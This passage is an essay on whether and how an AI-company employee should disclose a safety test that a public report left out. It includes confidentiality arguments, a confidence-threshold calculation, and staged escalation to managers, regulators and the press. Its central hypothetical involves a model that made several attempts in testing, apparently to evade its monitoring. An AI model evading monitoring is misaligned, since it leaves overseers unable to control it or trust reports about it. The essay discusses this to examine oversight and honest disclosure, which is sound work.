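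The code would also have to name someone who can receive a report and is bound to keep it secret. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a dissent channel that must resolve concerns rather than just record them. A surrogate would argue the case so that the dissenter could stay anonymous. Companies could make the code binding by writing into their contracts that an NDA does not apply when the code allows a researcher to speak. Governments could require this of companies that refuse.

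Experience may be the hardest part to supply. The most valuable engineering codes came from problems engineers had faced, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). AI researchers have few well-documented cases to learn from, and companies keep many of the details confidential.

### The companies' case

AI companies have serious reasons to want employees to keep their promises, even when an employee is worried about safety.

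A leak reaches everyone, including thieves, rivals and hostile governments, and nobody can take it back. Any prompts in the case B log would help someone trying to defeat the same monitoring elsewhere. The employee may be a poor judge of which details are dangerous, because that depends on what attackers already know.

The employee also sees only part of the evidence. Another team may have found that the test was faulty, or retrained the model and tested it again. Suppose 100 employees at various companies each find a file that seems to contradict a safety report, and in 70 cases another file resolves the contradiction. If all 100 go to the press, 70 of the stories will be wrong.

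Disclosure can also damage trust. A company that fears leaks can let fewer people see its test results, including fewer of its own safety staff. If 400 people can read the results and each has a 1 percent chance of noticing a serious omission, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one will notice it, but with only five readers the chance falls to 5 percent. A leak could therefore make the next omission much harder to catch. Testers may also stop writing down awkward results, much as the dissenting judge feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists.

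The unilateralist's curse applies to everyone with access to the confidential file, and someone who discloses its contents may know less than the colleagues who stay silent.

### What the replies leave standing

The danger from thieves and rivals is a good reason for an employee to limit what he reveals and to whom, but a poor reason to tell nobody. He could tell a regulator about the discrepancy without sending the prompts, and a regulator that then demands the log has its own duties to protect it. Government offices also have leaks and break-ins, which is another reason to send them only what they need.

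Some leaks embarrass a company without giving anyone a better way to build or attack a model. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI company staff to object more loudly, describes one such leak, of a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. The bill would have cut back the states' power to regulate AI. After the text leaked and drew heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

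Because the employee sees only part of the evidence, he should ask the company for an explanation before accusing it of anything. The company has the rest of the evidence, so if a second test explains the first, someone there can show it to him. If the company refuses to explain, it can't keep arguing that he should stay silent because he doesn't know enough.

The argument about trust is the hardest to answer. Nobody has measured how much AI companies restrict information after a leak, though some plausibly would. But they could also publish accurate reports, which would leave honest employees with less to leak. Restricting access also hurts the company, because it shuts out people who might have spotted a fault before customers did. And if employees never spoke, a company could leave any test it liked out of its reports. The trust argument therefore supports trying internal channels first,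 but it is weaker once they have failed.

Jing (2023) argues in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that the theory of whistleblowing as one of the ways an organisation corrects itself works for organisations that are already open and accountable. In secretive ones, the channels for correction tend to be broken, and individuals have to act on their own.

The unilateralist's curse does less damage when the recipient must keep the report secret. A regulator can check a mistaken report and drop it, but a newspaper story stays online even if it is wrong.

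### How sure the employee has to be

Let p be the chance that the employee in case B is right that the omission hides a real danger. Let B be the benefit of telling someone if he is right, and C the harm if he is wrong. Telling them is better than silence if

p > C / (B + C)

The amounts in the table are invented. The last column compares each recipient with the one in the row above, because he shouldn't go to the press if telling a regulator would do nearly as much good.

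| Recipient | Benefit if right | Harm if wrong | How sure, compared with silence | How sure, compared with the previous recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | $5 million | $50,000 | 1% | – |
| Regulator | $15 million | $1 million | 6% | 9% |
| Press | $20 million | $20 million | 50% | 79% |

So he needs very little confidence to ask a manager and a great deal to skip the regulator and call a journalist. If the regulator has already failed to act, he is again comparing disclosure with silence, and the confidence he needs to go to the press falls from 79 to 50 percent. Breaking a promise also does harm whether he is right or wrong. If he values that harm at $2 million, the threshold rises from 50 to 55 percent. Some people would refuse to put a dollar value on a promise, but they still have to decide how much danger justifies breaking one.

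### Case B, step by step

The employee should first check the evidence, using only files he is allowed to open. He needs to know which version of the model the testers used, whether the company released that version, and what the testers counted as an attempt. Six attempts in 200 runs is 3 percent, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6 percent. If the rate really were 3 percent, another 200 runs of the same test would have only a 0.2 percent chance (0.97^200) of producing no attempts. If a repeat before the release produced none, that would suggest someone had fixed the model or the test.

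He can stop here if the file describes an earlier version and the released version passed the same test, provided the report doesn't claim to cover both. If the version matches, or he can't tell without asking, he has enough reason to raise the concern. He should also separate public matters from private ones, as Santa Clara University's *Whistle Blowing in the Public Sector* advises. The test result concerns the public, but the name of the tester who ran it probably doesn't.

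He can first raise the problem internally by asking whoever is responsible for the report which tests this sentence covers and why this one isn't among them. He doesn't need to accuse anyone. Novakovic, drawing on the philosopher Matthew Pianalto, argues that moral courage includes treating opponents as people who can give reasons and change their minds. A question also does little harm if he is mistaken. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly wants staff to report dangerous capabilities well before they reach the level that would justify a pause.

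He can stop if the company corrects the report and tells its customers, or shows him evidence that the test was faulty. A manager's assurance that "we looked into it" isn't enough, because he can't check it. If he hears nothing within a reasonable time, say two weeks, he should try someone more senior or the anonymous channel. If they also do nothing, or someone tells him to forget about the file, he has a good reason to go outside the company. He can skip raising it internally if he has solid grounds to expect that the people he tells would destroy the evidence.

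He needs a lawyer of his own, because the company's lawyers represent the company, and the rule of going "up and not out" suggests that they would take what he told them to its executives. If he fears retaliation, he should find that lawyer before he sends the first message. The lawyer can explain whom the law protects him for telling and which documents he may hand over, and may also notice that the report's wording is narrower than he thought, which would be a reason to stop. A high risk of a lawsuit can excuse him from speaking even if the report is inaccurate.

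By now he would have a file that contradicts a public statement, and the company would have neither explained the contradiction nor corrected the statement. That is enough to justify telling a regulator, even if he thinks a disaster is unlikely. He should give the date and the figure, quote the sentence that the test contradicts, and say where the log is.

It is harder to say whether he *must* do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for De George, a duty to speak depends on the chance of success and the effect on the whistleblower. Tyler Shultz reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a regulator, and dealing with its lawyers cost him and his family hundreds of thousands of dollars. The employee could lose $2 million in equity, and OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 give him reason to take that risk seriously. If he helped to write the report, he probably has a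 duty to correct it despite the risk. If he only found the file, reporting it seems admirable but perhaps more than anyone can demand of him.

He can stop if the regulator gets the report corrected or establishes that the omission was harmless. Silence from the regulator is ambiguous, because investigations are often confidential. He could ask after three months whether anyone is looking at his report and offer to answer questions.

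Public reports raise more ethical questions than internal or regulatory ones, according to Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*. Going public can still be right. Jeff Morris spent five years trying to get the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the country's financial regulator to deal with advisers who were harming elderly customers. In 2013 he went to the media. The bank dismissed the advisers, and the story helped bring about a national inquiry. Novakovic also reports that the bank fired Morris, his family left, and he developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

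Under Morris's standard, the employee should go public only if the regulator has failed to act or lacks the power to, people are still relying on the report, and publicity has a real chance of changing something. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, similarly thinks that revealing state secrets can be justified if the disclosure is suitably constrained and the public ought to know the information. In case B, that would mean revealing the omission, and perhaps the figure, but not the prompts.

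He should hold back if the company has already withdrawn the model, though he can still press for a correction through the regulator. He should also hold back if he could convince people only by publishing the prompts. He could instead show the log to an expert who agrees to keep it confidential and to say publicly whether it supports his claim. That would still breach his NDA, but it would put far fewer people at risk than publishing the prompts would.

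An urgent danger could change the order. Suppose he learns that a power company, relying on the statement about monitoring, will connect the model to its control room next week. Waiting two weeks for a manager's reply would then take too long. The therapists' rule suggests warning the people in danger, and a private call to the power company's safety chief would protect them sooner than a newspaper article and reveal much less. That call might give him less legal protection than a call to a regulator, so he should make both if there is time.
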